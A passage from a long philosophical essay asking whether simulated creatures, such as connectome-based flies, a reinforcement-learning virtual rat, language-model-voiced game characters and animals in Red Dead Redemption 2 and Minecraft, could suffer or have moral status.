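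The software engineer Alex Wormuth fed the picture from Doom into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the game. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that whenever the fly took damage, the program sent a pulse to two dopamine cells called PPL101. In a living fly, these cells help it learn to avoid smells that came with an electric shock. *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times article in Business Standard, instead describes a reward, in which the fly's dopamine system responds when the fly kills an enemy. Wormuth said the fly had killed one but probably hadn't learned that killing was the point.

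The virtual fly made some people uneasy, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that it was being tortured. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He points out that the connectome contributes little to many of these demonstrations. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but the demonstration's creator said that the fly had learned a single track and barely used what it saw.

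Mineault's reply is convincing for these flies. A pulse to two cells resembles an injury about as little as the chemical called Punishment does in a Norn, and the Doom fly has no wound or pain. But his technical reasons concern what present models leave out, so they give no reason to think a model could never feel.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

John Searle distinguished strong AI from weak AI, as Elamrani (2025) explains in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really understands things, while weak AI treats the program only as a useful tool for studying the mind, as a weather model is for studying the weather. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle remarked that nobody expects to get wet from a simulated rainstorm, as Dennett had of a hurricane, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation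 of understanding to understand.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad applies the same idea to OpenWorm. In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, he says that a real waterfall is wet, whereas a simulated one is "just squiggles". A computer running a model of a worm follows rules for turning some symbols into others, and Harnad thinks this can't produce feeling, however realistically the simulated worm moves.

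We know that a simulated waterfall isn't wet because nobody standing by the computer gets splashed. One weakness of comparing it to a simulated worm is that pain is bad for the one who has it, and even a real worm's pain wouldn't hurt the person watching. The researcher's lack of pain is therefore no evidence about whether the simulated worm feels any.

Some things are also still real when they are simulated, such as a Norn's learning. If a program imitates an old pocket calculator and someone enters 17 + 25, the program displays 42 and has really added the numbers. Adding requires only that the right steps lead to one another, whereas being wet requires water. The storm example can't show whether suffering is more like adding or like being wet.

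Searle and Harnad could reply that even the sum needs a person, since the marks on the display mean 42 only to someone who can read them. A dog's toothache hurts whether or not anyone interprets it, so if computation exists only relative to an observer, pain can't consist of computation. This argument is better than the one about rain, but it proves less than it seems to. Although only we take the numbers to stand for neurons, the electrical states that carry those numbers affect one another whether or not anyone is watching. The question is whether causes arranged in that pattern are enough for pain.

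The evidence from animals doesn't settle this, because in an animal the pattern of signals and the material change together. For example, a local anaesthetic stops a toothache by blocking channels in the nerve, which changes both the nerve's chemistry and which signals reach the brain.

In the same article, Dennett says that a sufficiently complex model "would be not importantly different from the real thing". The Harvard neuroscientist Jeffrey Lichtman goes further and says, somewhat to his own surprise, that even the equation in some sense feels pain, because it behaves as if it does. As stated, his criterion is too broad, because it would also count the robotic patients as feeling pain. Dennett's claim is easier to defend if the complexity he means includes the processes that produce the behaviour.

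The philosopher Ned Block tried to show that even the right processes wouldn't be enough. He imagined a huge number of people with radios, each playing the part of one neuron, together copying the organisation of a human brain. It seems absurd that the crowd as a whole could be in pain. A roundworm version would need only 302 people. If they passed one another the signals that a worm's neurons exchange when acid touches it, few of us would think that the group was in pain. This intuition is weak evidence on its own, though, because most of us wouldn't guess that a kilogram or so of wet grey tissue could feel pain either, if we didn't already know.

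### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the 1990s, David Chalmers published an argument from gradual replacement, which was meant to improve on comparing intuitions about whole systems. Suppose a woman has a bad toothache, and a surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of her brain carries on as before, and so does she. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one, until the whole brain is made of chips. She holds her jaw and complains of the pain throughout.

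Chalmers concluded that her pain would most likely remain after chips replaced her neurons, because he found both ways it could stop implausible. It could vanish all at once when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that one cell in billions could make that difference. Or it could fade, so that halfway through she would have only a mild ache while sincerely insisting that it was agony, although nothing had gone wrong with her reasoning.

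Searle imagined a patient whose neurons are replaced by chips, and whose experience shrinks while she hears her own voice say that all is well. This frightening picture is hard to reconcile with the replacement itself, because her dismay would have to happen somewhere, and the chips are doing just what her neurons did when she wasn't dismayed.

The argument is weaker for a fly, because a fly makes no claims about how it feels and so wouldn't be absurdly mistaken if its pain were fading. Someone who accepts the conclusion for the woman could still extend it to the fly, since it would be strange if chips could replace neurons in people but not in insects. A defender would also have to extend the argument from chips inside a head to a program on an ordinary computer, perhaps by imagining that the computer calculates each chip's signals and sends them by radio.

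Replacement also requires parts that work exactly like the originals, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts anyone could make them from very different materials. As Butlin and Lappas explain, he thinks large patterns of electrical activity spread across the brain may help explain what experience is like, and that these patterns depend on the brain's chemistry. If the patterns affect when neurons fire, the chips would have to reproduce them, which may be impossible in practice. If they never affect firing, Chalmers can answer that the woman would keep complaining without them.

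Chalmers's argument supports only a copy good enough to replace the original part by part, and present fly models fall well short of that. Flies have a large neuron called APL, which inhibits the memory cells in the mushroom body. Software predicted the wrong chemical for APL from the images, so in the model of Minnick and colleagues it excites those cells instead. Replacing just this neuron in a living fly with the model's version would change how the fly responds to smells. The argument therefore does not support the idea that today's simulated flies feel anything.

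### Anil Seth on life and consciousness

Searle's rainstorm analogy doesn't explain why feeling should need a particular material, but Anil Seth offers an explanation. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body and the world, mainly to keep the animal alive. Many scientists hold that a computer could make the same kind of predictions. Seth argues that in a living thing this prediction can't be separated from what the cells are made of, because it is continuous with metabolism, the process by which cells keep themselves going. On this view, which he calls biological naturalism, only something alive can be conscious.

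A simulated worm could have a simulated metabolism and still not be alive in this sense. When a Norn's energy falls to zero, the program marks it as dead, but the computer keeps running normally. No physical thing was working to keep itself intact, as a starving worm's cells are.

Seth's view would rule out suffering in every simulation discussed here. It would not mean that real roundworms suffer, because being alive may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

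The neuroscientist Mark Solms also thinks that functions basic to life are crucial for consciousness. But Butlin and Lappas report that he believes an artificial system could have these functions if it organised and maintained itself, predicted its surroundings and balanced several separate needs against one another. Solms thinks people could build such a system and that it would be conscious. Chalmers has called the claim that consciousness needs biology "highly contentious".

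Seth's argument doesn't show that consciousness requires life, even though every conscious being we know of is alive and has a brain that helps to keep it alive. Every flying animal flaps or glides on living tissue, yet aeroplanes fly without it. Seth can reply that consciousness may be more like digestion than flight, and nobody has shown that he is wrong. His account gives us more reason to doubt that a perfect copy would feel anything, but not enough to be certain that it wouldn't.

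### The tyrant's box of subjects

Stanisław Lem's story "The Seventh Sally", from his 1965 collection *The Cyberiad*, is about the harm that being wrong can do. Trurl, a brilliant inventor, meets a cruel king who wants his throne back after his people threw him out. Trurl won't inflict him on real subjects again, so he builds him a miniature kingdom in a box, with towns, armies and citizens to tax, flog and execute. Trurl goes home thinking he has satisfied the king without hurting anyone.

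Trurl's friend Klapaucius is horrified. Trurl protests that the citizens are only a model and that their suffering is only the movement of tiny particles. Klapaucius replies that Trurl's own suffering is nothing more than that. He asks Trurl to imagine a torturer with a crude wax doll, whose torture of it is only a mockery of cruelty. Someone then makes a doll that groans when the torturer hits it, and then one that begs for mercy and fears death. Klapaucius says that if the maker is good enough, the imitation of suffering becomes suffering.

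The early dolls resemble the creatures in most games. A doll with a recorded groan is in the same position as a worm in Worms Armageddon, however good the recording is. Klapaucius is too quick to say that a sufferer is simply whoever behaves like one, since a good enough puppet would pass that test. His argument is much stronger for the citizens, because Trurl gave them working minds as well as convincing voices. By the time the two inventors return, the citizens have overthrown the king, left the box and shot him into orbit. The revolt proves that they could plan. Whether they ever felt the whip is still open to dispute, but it would be rash to give the king another box.

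If Klapaucius is right about the citizens, the king wronged them, and his enjoyment of cruelty isn't the only objection to what he did. Trurl would share the blame even though he meant to spare people, because he created the victims and gave them to a torturer. The citizens' size would make no difference, and making the kingdom more realistic would have made things worse. A game studio would face a similar problem if, to make its animals react more convincingly, it copied the nervous systems that produce pain instead of just animating pain.

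Copying would also make it easy to simulate many animals. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told the Harvard Political Review that virtual experiments would let scientists study thousands of animals instead of dozens. This would spare many real animals if the simulated ones feel nothing, but if they do feel, it could multiply the suffering that the experiments were meant to prevent.

### What depends on the living animal

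Trurl's citizens were copies of people, who undoubtedly suffer, but it is uncertain whether even real worms and flies do. A roundworm squirms away from a drop of acid, but an animal that had nociception and no pain might do the same. The evidence for flies is stronger. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues applied the eight criteria from Birch's team to insects and found that adult flies and mosquitoes met six, which counts as strong evidence by the Birch team's rule of thumb.

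If a real roundworm feels nothing, a faithful copy of it gives no new reason for moral concern, because the copy would only reproduce processes that make the worm squirm without suffering. Harnad and a functionalist could agree on this even if they disagreed about other simulations.

If real flies do feel pain, functionalists no longer agree with Harnad and Seth about whether a simulated copy would too. A functionalist would expect it to, provided that it had the processes that matter, which may well include the chemical signals and internal states that current models lack. Harnad and Seth would say that the copy feels nothing, however complete it becomes. Better maps of the fly's brain won't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every detail of the maps.

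## A virtual rat trained by reward and characters that speak through language models

The fly models begin with a map of a real brain, but no complete map of a rat's brain exists. The researchers who built a virtual rat instead copied the animal's body and trained an artificial neural network to move it, using reinforcement learning, which relies on numerical rewards. Real rats also learn from rewards and punishments, and the evidence that they feel pain is very strong by the criteria of Birch's team. If a low score hurts the virtual rat as an electric shock hurts a real one, training it would be cruel.

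### A rat's body and a network that had to learn

For *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues measured laboratory rats and reproduced their bodies in a physics program, adding a skin only for appearance. A neural network can move the body in 38 independent ways. A camera on the head provides a 64-by-64-pixel image, and other sensors measure the joint angles, the body's balance and whether the paws are touching anything.

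A single network learned four tasks:

- Run along a corridor and jump over gaps, with a reward for keeping to a target speed.
- Collect blue orbs in a maze, with a reward for each orb.
- Climb out of a hilly bowl, with more reward the farther the rat gets from the centre.
- Tap a ball with a forepaw and tap it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100, with a reward for each tap.

The network wasn't told which task it faced, so it had to infer this from the camera. It learned to run, jump, climb and rear up on its hind legs. Activity in one part of the network, the core, changed slowly, over one to ten seconds, and Merel and colleagues thought it probably represented the situation and the reward. This is the closest the rat comes to tracking how well its life is going. But the orbs aren't food, the rat has no hunger, and none of the tasks involves an injury.

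### Learning to move like a real rat

The first virtual rat often moved unnaturally. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* by training a network to imitate real rats. They filmed seven rats in a circular arena for 607 hours and hung Cheerios on strings to keep them moving. Fifty times a second, the network received the state of the virtual body and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second, then computed the forces to apply at the joints.

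Four of the five parts of the reward measured how closely the virtual body matched the real one. The part for position was:

reward = exp(−100 × d²)

Here d is the distance between the two rats' centres of mass, ignoring height, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. With d in metres, a perfect match scores 1, an error of 5 centimetres scores 0.78 and an error of 10 centimetres scores 0.37. The only part of the reward that could be negative was a small penalty for using force.

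When a real rat stood up to reach a Cheerio, the virtual rat stood up because matching the real rat's posture earned a reward. If a real rat had limped on a sore paw, the virtual rat would have earned more reward the more closely it copied the limp. Its reward did not depend on how the real rat felt.

The researchers had also put electrodes in the real rats' motor cortex and in part of the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps control movement. They tried to predict when each neuron would fire, using either measurements of the rat's movements or the activity of the virtual rat's network as it made the same movements. The network's activity predicted the firing better than any feature of the movements did. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) fixed a bug that had wrongly excluded many neurons. The number of neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from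 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions stayed the same.

This is better evidence than lifelike walking, which even the digital sphinx produced with a worm's brain. It suggests that the network and the rat's brain use similar methods to turn a desired posture into forces. But nobody compared the network with the parts of a rat's brain that make pain unpleasant, and nothing in its training would have favored developing an equivalent.

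### Later virtual rats

Other groups have since built on this work. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the imitation method to other species. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a virtual rat that learns from one hour of recorded movement and then forages by following a scent to treats scattered around an arena. Each treat gives it a reward and disappears. When it needs to explore, it switches to random but natural movements. It also trots and gallops, although the rat in the recording did neither for long.

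The virtual rat has no hunger input, even though it forages as an animal with needs would. It receives only the state of its body and the scent. A Norn at least learns to eat only when its hunger drive is high. The rat is also effectively "blind and deaf", according to the paper.

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, modelled a virtual rat's neural network on circuits in the spinal cord of mammals. The rat learned to walk and change gait without imitation. When they switched off particular types of cell, its gait changed in ways that biologists already knew from real animals. Its wiring is more like a living rat's, but that doesn't settle whether it suffers, because the spinal cord can react to harm before any pain is felt, as when it starts pulling a hand off a hot stove.

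### Whether a negative reward hurts

A programmer who wanted a virtual rat to avoid a hot floor would probably give it a negative reward for standing there. Simple algebra shows why we can't conclude from the sign alone that negative rewards are the rat's pain and positive ones its pleasure.

A learning program tries to maximise the total reward it can expect, counting later rewards for less. The value V of a situation is:

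V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. Suppose that the task never ends and the programmer adds the same amount, c, to every reward. Every value then rises by:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, every value rises by 2/0.1, which is 20. Imagine a rat that can spend eternity on either a warm floor or a hot one:

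| | Warm floor | Hot floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward per step | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Original value | −5 | −15 |
| Reward per step after adding 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New value | 15 | 5 |

The warm floor is better by 10 in both versions. Every option gains the same 20, so the best behaviour doesn't change. If negative rewards were suffering and positive rewards were pleasure, the programmer could turn endless suffering into endless pleasure by adding 2 to every reward, without changing what the rat does. It is hard to believe that adding a constant could have that effect.

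The result doesn't always hold for tasks that can end. Aldarondo's team, for example, stopped an attempt whenever the virtual rat strayed too far from the movements it was copying. If the rat on the warm floor could also end its task, after which it would get no more reward, staying would be worth −5 and ending would be worth 0, so the rat should end the task at once. If the programmer then added 2 to every reward, staying would be worth 15, so the rat should stay.

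Whether the rat chooses to end the task depends on how the programmer scores an ending, which is a reason not to treat that choice as a natural dividing line between good and bad lives. If ending the task now earns a one-off reward of 20, the rat will choose to end it again, because 20 is more than 15.

It is also unclear whether the reward reaches the rat. The network that Aldarondo's team trained takes in the state of the body and the movements to copy, but not the reward. The reward goes to the training program, which uses it to adjust the network's connections. After training, the rat would move the same way even if nobody calculated its reward. Bhattasali and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many versions of a network and favours the settings that score well, so the score is closer to a breeder's record for choosing animals than to a reward or punishment an animal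 receives.

### Better or worse than expected

Another proposal ties good and bad feelings to surprise. Many learning programs calculate a prediction error, δ, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the program expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one and r is the reward for moving between them. If the rat expects to stay on the warm floor but finds itself stuck on the hot one, the error in the original version is −0.5 + 0.9 × (−15) − (−5), or −9. After the programmer adds 2 to every reward, the error is 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 15, which is also −9. In general, the change adds c to the reward, γc/(1 − γ) to the discounted next value and c/(1 − γ) to the old value, which is subtracted, so the additions cancel out. If the programmer makes the change partway through the rat's life, the errors will differ until its predictions adjust.

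The programmer therefore can't move the prediction error's zero by adding a constant to the rewards. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, describes evidence that short bursts of dopamine signal prediction error in animals' brains. In 2015 the computer scientists Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike defined a learning program's happiness as its prediction error.

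This definition suits relief and disappointment, but it fits pain badly. A rat that has been on the hot floor for a long time expects to stay there, so its error is −1.5 + 0.9 × (−15) − (−15) = 0. By this measure, pain stops being bad once the sufferer expects it, but chronic pain still hurts people who expect it every day.

Tomasik has a different reason for rejecting the equation of dopamine with pleasure. After an animal learns that a cue predicts food, the dopamine burst comes with the cue, but we know from our own experience that the main pleasure comes from eating. He therefore ties pleasure to the reward, r, and not to the prediction error. This better matches the experience of eating, but it brings back the problem of the sign.

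Elsewhere in the paper, he imagines a robot that compares its present reward with its own past average. Rewards far above the average stand for pleasure, and rewards far below it stand for pain. Adding 2 to every reward would make no difference to this robot either. But if it spent its whole life on the hot floor, its average would equal the hot floor's reward, so by this measure it would never suffer.

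None of these numbers on its own looks like pain. Pain also takes over an animal's attention, whereas in most learning programs a low reward only changes what the program is likely to do next time.

### Tomasik's argument about learning agents

Tomasik nevertheless thinks that learning programs already deserve a very small amount of moral concern. His 2014 paper applies his view that sentience comes in degrees to reinforcement learning. He argues that these programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains, and that these operations matter to welfare in a way that most shared abilities don't. For example, people and computers can both do arithmetic, but nobody thinks this gives computers interests. Rewards are different because they determine what the program is trying to get.

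He admits that several things that usually occur together in an animal can occur separately. Neuroscientists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and both from learning about it. Addicts, for example, can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. A virtual rat certainly learns, and it arguably wants the treats in its arena, but the case that it likes them is much weaker.

The main objection to Tomasik's argument is that if systems in our own brains can do this kind of work without any feeling, a program that does similar work may not feel anything either. The example of Muehlhauser's injured ankle led to the same objection about game characters.

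Tomasik replies that such systems may be conscious "to themselves", even though the part of the brain that produces speech has no access to it. He compares this to sedation with midazolam, which doctors use when they pass a camera into the gut. In a survey of German doctors, most reported that some patients fought back fiercely or that staff had to hold them down, yet most patients remembered none of it afterwards. We shouldn't conclude that they felt no pain just because they couldn't report it later.

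That is right about the patients, but they were awake and moaning, with whole human brains. Their case shows that someone can suffer without remembering it, but it doesn't show that a small part of the brain can suffer while the person feels fine. Tomasik's reply shows only that hidden feelings in our own brains are possible, whereas his argument about programs requires them to be likely.

### Characters that plead in words

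Unlike a virtual rat, some game characters can now tell players how they feel, or seem to. In May 2025, Epic Games let Fortnite players recruit a Darth Vader who answered whatever they said. A Google language model generated his lines, and players soon got him to swear. inZOI, a life simulation released that spring, can use a small language model to help some of its characters decide what to do.

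A studio could do the same for a fox. When a player shot it, the game would reduce its health and send the language model a sentence such as "A bullet hit the fox in the leg." The model would write a plea for mercy, and another program would read it aloud. A player might find the plea much harder to ignore than a yelp.

But the plea is weak evidence that anything feels pain. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. That text includes war memoirs, crime novels and fables, so the model has learned what wounded people and animal characters say. It would write a convincing plea whether or not it felt anything. It would also write convincing thanks if the studio told it that the fox enjoys being shot.

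The plea adds little evidence that the fox has feelings. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we first give the fox a 1% chance of having feelings. If a fox with feelings would plead 95% of the time and a fox without them 90% of the time, hearing the plea raises the chance only to about 1.05%. If foxes without feelings pleaded 1% of the time, the same plea would raise it to about 49%. A stranger's scream in the street is more like the second case, because people who aren't hurt or frightened seldom scream.

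In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tried a less direct test. They asked several language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, and told them that the best-scoring choice would cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the threatened pain was severe enough. Birch's team looked for similar trade-offs in crabs. But the crabs received real shocks, while the models were only told about pain and may have been imitating the many people in human writing who give up money to avoid agony.

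It is also hard to say who would be suffering when a talking fox is hurt, because the same model might write the lines for the fox, the hunter and the shopkeeper. If there is any feeling in the model, it may not belong to the fox, and it may not be unpleasant even when the fox says it is.

As with the robotic patients' grimaces, though, discounting the plea doesn't show that the model feels nothing.

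### Chalmers on conscious game characters

In 2022 Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. PC Gamer then asked David Chalmers whether game characters could ever be conscious. *Technophilosopher Claims AI Game Characters Have Feelings And Should Have Rights* (Lilly, 2022) reports that he said yes, and added that their lives are real and that "any conscious being deserves rights".

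The headline goes further than Chalmers did. Asked what characters could be, he said that a simulated character could be conscious and that it would deserve rights if it were. His example was a simulation of a human brain in silicon, which no game contains. Someone can accept both claims and still think it is fine to shoot the guards in Skyrim, because neither implies that those guards are conscious.

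In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers lists features whose absence might have kept the AI systems of 2023 from being conscious, including senses, a body, models of the world and of oneself, signals that loop back through the system, a workspace that shares information across the whole system, and unified agency. The virtual rat of Merel and colleagues has a simulated body, a camera and a network with loops, so in some ways it comes closer to having these features than a talking fox that has only words. Chalmers thinks a system with all of them would quite possibly be conscious, but he doesn't treat the list as a guarantee.

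### Minds without pleasure or pain

The question so far has been whether these creatures feel anything good or bad, but Chalmers thinks a being could matter without such feelings. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", more extreme versions of the unemotional aliens in Star Trek. They see, think and act, and they may want to advance science or help their families, but nothing ever feels pleasant or unpleasant to them. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

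Chalmers supports this by considering people whose feelings are very faint. If a Vulcan doesn't matter at all, then either these people hardly matter or their faint feelings make an enormous moral difference. He finds both conclusions hard to accept.

The philosopher Declan Smithies disagrees. He describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It is conscious, but nothing we do could make its life better or worse, so he thinks it has no moral status. Chalmers is unsure about the blob but more confident that beings that consciously think or act have moral status. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being some moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status.

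Smithies also borrows the case of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. Smithies says the man has no good reason to turn them on. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they judge their goals to be important. The virtual rat that collects blue orbs seems much more like the man. It has learned to go to the orbs, but there is no sign that it judges them worth having. Chalmers's defence of the Vulcans therefore gives us little reason for moral concern about the rat, even if we suppose that the rat is conscious.

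Others think agency could be enough for moral concern, even without consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some programs built around language models may already have wellbeing, because they have beliefs and desires and can get what they want. One of their examples is the 25 characters in Smallville, a game-like town created by researchers at Stanford and Google. The characters planned their days, remembered conversations and spread the news of a Valentine's Day party.

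If the party fell through, one of the characters would fail at something she was working towards, but it is doubtful that this would be bad for her. The researchers gave her the wish to hold a party by writing it into her description, and they could just as easily have made her dread parties. People don't choose all their desires either, but a person whose party falls through is usually unhappy about it, and that unhappiness may be most of what makes the failure bad.

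Chalmers leans towards thinking that consciousness is necessary for moral concern, but not firmly. He imagines a choice between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of "zombies", beings that act like people but experience nothing. In practice he would kill the chicken, because he might be wrong about the zombies.

### How much a small chance should count

Chalmers's choice relies on the principle that we should give a being's possible suffering weight in proportion to how likely it is. The same principle applies to games. We already treat other risks this way. Drivers slow down near schools, for example, even though a child probably won't run out. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that we should give at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and they suggest one in a thousand as a cautious threshold.

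Even a small chance that game characters suffer can matter in a popular game. If ten million players each shot 100 talking foxes, they would shoot a billion in total. If each fox had a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering, the expected number that suffer would be a million. That number is an average, not a likely outcome. The foxes all run on the same code, so most likely none of them feels anything, but there is a small chance that nearly all of them do.

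The obvious objection is that this spreads concern too widely. Few people would claim to be certain that a Goomba feels nothing, and there have been an enormous number of Goombas. If we multiply a tiny chance of suffering by a large enough number, stamping on Goombas could rank as worse than keeping hens in cages, although the evidence that hens suffer is far stronger. The chances are also largely guesses, and someone could raise an estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand without any new evidence.

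A threshold excludes Goombas, but it is partly arbitrary, and which characters pass it still depends on guesses. It is better to ask for a positive reason to suspect feeling, as Birch does with his sentience candidates. Being unable to prove that something feels nothing isn't such a reason, since we can't prove that about Goombas or bricks either. The virtual rat's learning and its resemblance to a real rat's motor cortex give it a slightly better claim to moral concern than a Goomba has. The talking fox's plea adds almost nothing to its claim, although people who study language models may find other reasons for concern.

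When there is a real chance of suffering, an easy precaution is usually worth taking, but in these cases it is hard to say what the precaution would be. A studio could stop the fox from begging, which would spare the players distress but not help the fox if it really suffers. A researcher could add 2 to all of the rat's rewards, but nobody knows whether that would make its life better.

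## Animals in Red Dead Redemption 2 and Minecraft

Most of the animals that players kill do not learn, as a virtual rat can, or plead, as a fox with a language model can. Red Dead Redemption 2, a western that Rockstar Games released in 2018, has some of the most realistic animals in any game, including stallions whose testicles shrink in the cold. Minecraft, which the Swedish studio Mojang finished in 2011, has much simpler animals, such as pigs made of pink boxes.

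In Red Dead Redemption 2, the player controls Arthur Morgan, an outlaw in 1899 who can hunt deer for meat and pelts. A clean shot kills a deer at once and keeps the pelt valuable. After a bad shot, the deer runs off bleeding, and Arthur may find it lying on the ground, crying out, and kill it with a knife. He also has a horse, which the player feeds, brushes and calms when it is frightened. If the horse dies, it stays dead unless the player reloads a saved game.

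The game scores some of this conduct in honour points. Simon Coghlan, a philosopher with a background in veterinary science, and Lucy Sparrow, who studies how people use computers, describe honour as a measure of how socially acceptable Arthur is in his world. They write in *Is violence against virtual animals an ethical issue?* that he loses as much honour for killing his own horse as for killing an innocent person. He loses a little for wounding an animal and leaving it to suffer, and gains a little for putting a fish back.

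Minecraft has no such score, and its farm animals are mainly supplies. Pigs provide pork, cows provide beef and leather, and chickens provide meat and feathers for arrows. If a player feeds wheat to two cows, a calf appears. In the Java edition, a pig has 10 health points and a blow from an iron sword normally removes 6, so the second blow kills it. After the first blow, the pig flashes red, squeals and runs. After the second, it topples over and vanishes, leaving raw pork chops.

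### Whether behaving like an animal is enough

Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the deer or the pig feels anything, but a view the philosopher John Danaher calls ethical behaviourism might seem to give them moral status anyway. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being we already agree has moral status, we should treat the robot as having that status too. Nobody can look into another mind, so we rely on behaviour to judge what a dog or a neighbour feels, and he thinks it would be inconsistent to accept that evidence for them but not for a machine. He doesn't claim that pain is nothing but behaviour.

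Neely (2019), in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, ties moral standing to interests, such as an interest in being free of pain. She thinks game characters have no interests and compares them to characters in dreams. Danaher could ask how she knows this, since interests are no easier to observe than pain.

The animals in these two games fail Danaher's own test, however, so we can exclude them without settling that dispute. A wounded deer in Red Dead Redemption 2 is convincing for perhaps a minute. A real deer that survived would keep favouring its injured leg, and might avoid the clearing where the hunter shot it. The game, like most with large open landscapes, instead removes animals that the player has left far behind and generates new ones when needed.

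A Minecraft pig's behaviour comes from a ranked list of actions. Fleeing after an injury is near the top, and following a player who holds a carrot is further down. The pig stops fleeing a few seconds after a blow, and will then approach the player who struck it if he holds out a carrot. A real pig would be much warier of someone who had just hit it with a sword.

Arthur's horse does better, because its responses depend partly on how the player has treated it over many hours. But their relationship consists largely of progress through four bonding levels, which unlock tricks such as rearing on command, whereas a real horse uses its memories of a rider in many more ways.

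A future studio might build a deer that behaved like a real one throughout its life, and Danaher's view would then imply that players should stop shooting it. He thinks a machine shouldn't lose its moral status just because somebody designed it. That seems right, but the design still affects what we can infer from the behaviour, as it did with the robotic patients' grimaces. A lifetime of flexible behaviour would be much harder to explain as imitation, which would make it much better evidence. Even then, a programmer could look at how the deer worked, and it would be strange to ignore the findings.

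### The reply that nobody gets hurt

If these animals feel nothing and nobody can wrong them, any reason to spare them must be indirect. Those called amoralists in this debate think there is no such reason, because the victims are virtual and no living being gets hurt.

The philosopher Morgan Luck, quoted in Tillson's *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* (2018), pointed out that this argument would equally excuse a game in which the player molests virtual children, a result most amoralists don't want. No real child is harmed, yet most people think that playing such a game would be wrong. An amoralist can accept that both games are permissible or look for a difference between them. But if "nobody gets hurt" fails as a defence of molesting virtual children, it can't be the whole defence of hunting virtual deer.

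The philosopher Thomas Pogge gives a weak reason against hurting virtual characters. He agrees that they have no interests to protect, but says that each of us presumably has better things to do to improve ourselves or the world (Pogge, 2011). That is no doubt true of punching a lifelike doll, but it is also true of doing crosswords, so it gives players no special reason to stop shooting virtual animals.

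### Kant and the enjoyment of cruelty

Immanuel Kant's argument against cruelty to animals applies unusually well to game animals, because it doesn't depend on any duty to the animals themselves. Kant thought we have no such duties, but he said in his lectures that a person who is cruel to animals also becomes hard in his dealings with people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he explained that cruelty dulls our sympathy with animals' suffering, and that this sympathy helps us treat one another well.

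The usual objection to Kant's argument, that beating a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, doesn't apply to a dog in a game. A better objection is that the process Kant described may not happen in games. A man who beats a real dog has to ignore its whimpering, and he may get better at this with practice, but a player who shoots a virtual deer knows there is no pain to ignore. Kant's argument would still work if the look and sound of suffering arouse sympathy whatever the player knows, and players' guilt suggests that this sometimes happens. But vets learn to stay calm around blood and crying animals, and few people think this makes them callous. Only experiments can show what practice at shooting virtual animals does to players.

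Virtue ethicists can object to some play regardless of the experiments' results. A player might deliberately shoot deer in the belly and follow them to enjoy watching them stumble. Even if he never hurts anyone, we might think something is wrong with him for taking pleasure in this, as some players of Creatures thought about the man who tortured Norns.

It matters what he enjoys, though. He may be curious about how carefully Rockstar animated the deer, or he may like imagining that a real animal is in agony. Only the second is clearly a pleasure in cruelty. The argument also doesn't apply to most hunting, since a player can enjoy tracking a deer and making a difficult shot without enjoying its cries. It would apply more easily to a game whose only attraction was the cries.

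### The stabbed photograph

The philosopher Christopher Bartel suggests an experiment for readers who think that what we do to images can't matter morally. He asks them to stab out the eyes in a photograph of someone they love. If they can bring themselves to do that, they are to leave the photograph where the person will find it, then explain that photographs have no moral status.

One reader objected that the example depends mostly on leaving the photograph, since finding it would upset the person. That is true of the second stage, but many people would hesitate even at the first, which nobody else need ever know about. Bartel explains this hesitation by saying that we are judging an attitude rather than the damage to a piece of paper. He could innocently burn his grandfather's photograph while clearing out old boxes, but burning it out of malice would be different because the malice would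 be directed at his grandfather.

Bartel applies the same idea to games. Some players of Red Dead Redemption 2 posted videos of themselves beating up a character who campaigns for women's right to vote, with titles such as "Beating up annoying feminist". The violence was fictional, but he thinks the attitude behind it was real. A player who killed game dogs because he hated dogs would also reveal a real attitude.

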